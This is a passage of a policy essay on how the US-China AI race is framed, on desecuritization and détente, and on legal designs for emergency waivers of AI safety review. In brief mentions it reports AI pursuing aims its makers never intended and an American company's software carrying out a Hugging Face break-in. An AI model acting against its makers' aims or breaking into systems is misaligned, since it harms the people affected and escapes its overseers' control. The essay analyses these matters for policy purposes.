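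They hope the new term will help to "normalize" debate about a technology whose abilities people often exaggerate. This is an attempt at rearticulation, since the term gives politicians a different account of what they are competing for. It is persuasive as a description, but it does less than hoped to relieve the pressure on safety review, because Mark Zuckerberg was already describing an innovation race when he asked senators for lighter regulation in 2018. It still helps, because listeners can weigh a claim about an innovation race against other things they value.

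The result is also limited because the strategy papers that Schmid and colleagues quote date from 2017 to 2021. Governments are very unlikely to describe their most aggressive plans in published strategies, and OpenAI's 2026 findings about Astra's hacking abilities have since made the comparison with a weapon harder to dismiss.

Silence is the least visible way to drop the race claim. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that nobody in Shenzhen raised the spying allegations connected with Nvidia, although they had dominated the news in Washington. Silence is Wæver's first option, and here it kept the meeting friendly. American trade groups that now argue from cost have also gone quiet about the race, but they still want state AI laws overridden. Their silence lets senators debate that request on ordinary terms, but it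 does not by itself advance safety review.

### Managing risk alongside competition

Sullivan and Bessent served presidents who agreed on little, but both now recommend competing hard while managing shared risks. Sullivan says he worked to keep the American lead and regards rivalry as the reason diplomacy is needed. Their approach is close to riskification, and it may be the most that Washington or Beijing would accept at present.

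Sullivan acknowledges that the comparison with nuclear arms control has limits. AI capabilities are hard to count, and civilian uses are hard to separate from military ones. He also points out that some of the danger comes from terrorists, or from AI that pursues aims its makers never intended, and a treaty between two states doesn't directly address either. In the United States private companies build the systems, so a diplomat can promise little without them. Experts also disagree about whether AI will take decades or a few years to change the world, which leaves negotiators unsure what they are bargaining over.

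Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) suggests a more concrete subject for the dialogue, which is what developers must do before they release a system. China already requires companies to test and register chatbots, while the American accord of September leaves outside evaluation voluntary. Matching rules would weaken the argument that safety review helps the rival, since the rival would be doing it too. Each side would still need some way to check the other's compliance, and the Chinese tests are partly designed to catch political speech, a feature no American government would want to copy.

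### What stands in the way

Changing how people talk about AI will not remove its military uses. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI in order to make decisions faster than its adversaries. An army that wins by deciding faster always has a reason to take people out of the decision. Liao supports the understanding between Trump and Xi for that reason, and he expects fatal mistakes to recur until a catastrophe forces a rethink. Arms control survived similar pressures in the 1970s, but only after the United States and the Soviet Union could photograph each other's launchers from space.

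Companies have a stake in the race story. Schmid and colleagues observe that researchers also appeal to nationalism to get money and political support. Nvidia is the largest company with an interest in countering the race story, but the scandal over smuggled chips has damaged its credibility. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a congressional hearing on 3 December that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Anyone who now argues that the chip trade is ordinary business first has to explain the smuggling.

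Politicians gain little by calming voters down. A leader who says the race is less urgent than people think will take the blame if China then does something alarming, while one who worries too much is unlikely to lose an election over it. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who expect new chip curbs and the changed politics of Washington after the midterms to strain the current détente. Trump's approach also relies heavily on his friendship with Xi, and Cold War détente was similarly weakened by its dependence on personal ties between leaders. "As long as you and I are in charge," Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, "we are never going to have a problem" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

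Officials also repeat the threat claim while negotiating. In the interview where he described the agreement on military AI, Bessent said the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He may well be right about the attacks. He did not ask for any safety rule to be set aside, but people who hear this claim will find it easier to believe the next speaker who asks for that.

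An American company's own software carried out the Hugging Face break-in, which strengthened the case for review. A similar accident that crossed the Pacific might give both governments a common danger to manage, just as the Cuban missile crisis led Washington and Moscow to set up a hotline, or it might look like an attack. Such incidents also make full desecuritization less likely, even if relations with China improve, because people who no longer fear China will have a new reason to fear the technology. Beijing has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools capable of hacking.

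### If the threat is real

The case for returning AI competition to ordinary politics assumes that less alarm would be better. Those who believe the race is real can answer that some alarms are correct, and that playing down a real enemy leaves a country unprepared. Détente offers some support for this view, since the secret Soviet biological weapons programme grew while Western governments were softening their language.

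Britain in the 1930s is a stronger example. In November 1936 Prime Minister Stanley Baldwin told the House of Commons that he would certainly have lost the election if he had campaigned for rearmament against Germany a few years earlier. Ordinary politics followed the voters' wish for peace, and Britain began to rearm late. An American who thinks China is close to a decisive lead in AI sees the same pattern in polls where large majorities favour slower AI development. On this view, the problem is that the public rejects the claim that there is a race, and a scholar who helps people talk about AI calmly is helping China.

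Much of this is right, but the British case also shows that a country can do a lot about a mortal danger within normal politics. From the mid-1930s Parliament voted larger defence budgets year after year, with debates and an opposition. Those budgets paid for the fighters and radar stations that mattered most in 1940. Parliament passed its sweeping emergency powers only in August 1939, days before the war. The government had earlier misjudged Germany, and it would have made the same mistake with emergency powers. Winston Churchill, who judged Germany better, argued his case in Parliament during those years.

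Moving AI competition into normal politics would likewise leave a government free to fund military research, restrict chip exports, catch spies and guard trained models. Legislatures already provide for all of these through statutes and budgets. But the government could no longer claim that the matter is too urgent for anyone to ask questions.

Ordinary law also handles grave dangers that move quickly. In 2004 Congress allowed the US Food and Drug Administration to authorize unapproved medicines during a declared emergency, on conditions that include evidence of likely benefit and the lack of an adequate approved alternative. During the coronavirus pandemic, companies overlapped the stages of their vaccine trials and began manufacturing before they had results. The agency reviewed the first vaccine while thousands of people were dying each day, and authorized it in December 2020, three weeks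 after the application. An AI statute could work in much the same way if it set out in advance the evidence needed for a waiver, who may shorten a review, and when the permission lapses.

A believer in the race can point to two differences from the vaccine case. The vaccine regulators had trial data from tens of thousands of volunteers, while evidence about a rival's secret laboratory is scarce and mostly classified. The second difference is lobbying, because once a law names the evidence that justifies a waiver, every company that wants one knows what to claim about China. Someone outside the company and the president's office would therefore need to check the evidence, such as a court or a legislative committee with access to secrets. American judges already review wiretaps on suspected foreign spies in this way, under a 1978 law that lets officials start an urgent wiretap and seek approval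 within days. The court that hears their requests has approved nearly all of them, which its defenders attribute to careful applications and its critics to deference. A court for AI waivers would have to be more willing to refuse, since it would hear mostly from officials who were sure that the rival was about to win.
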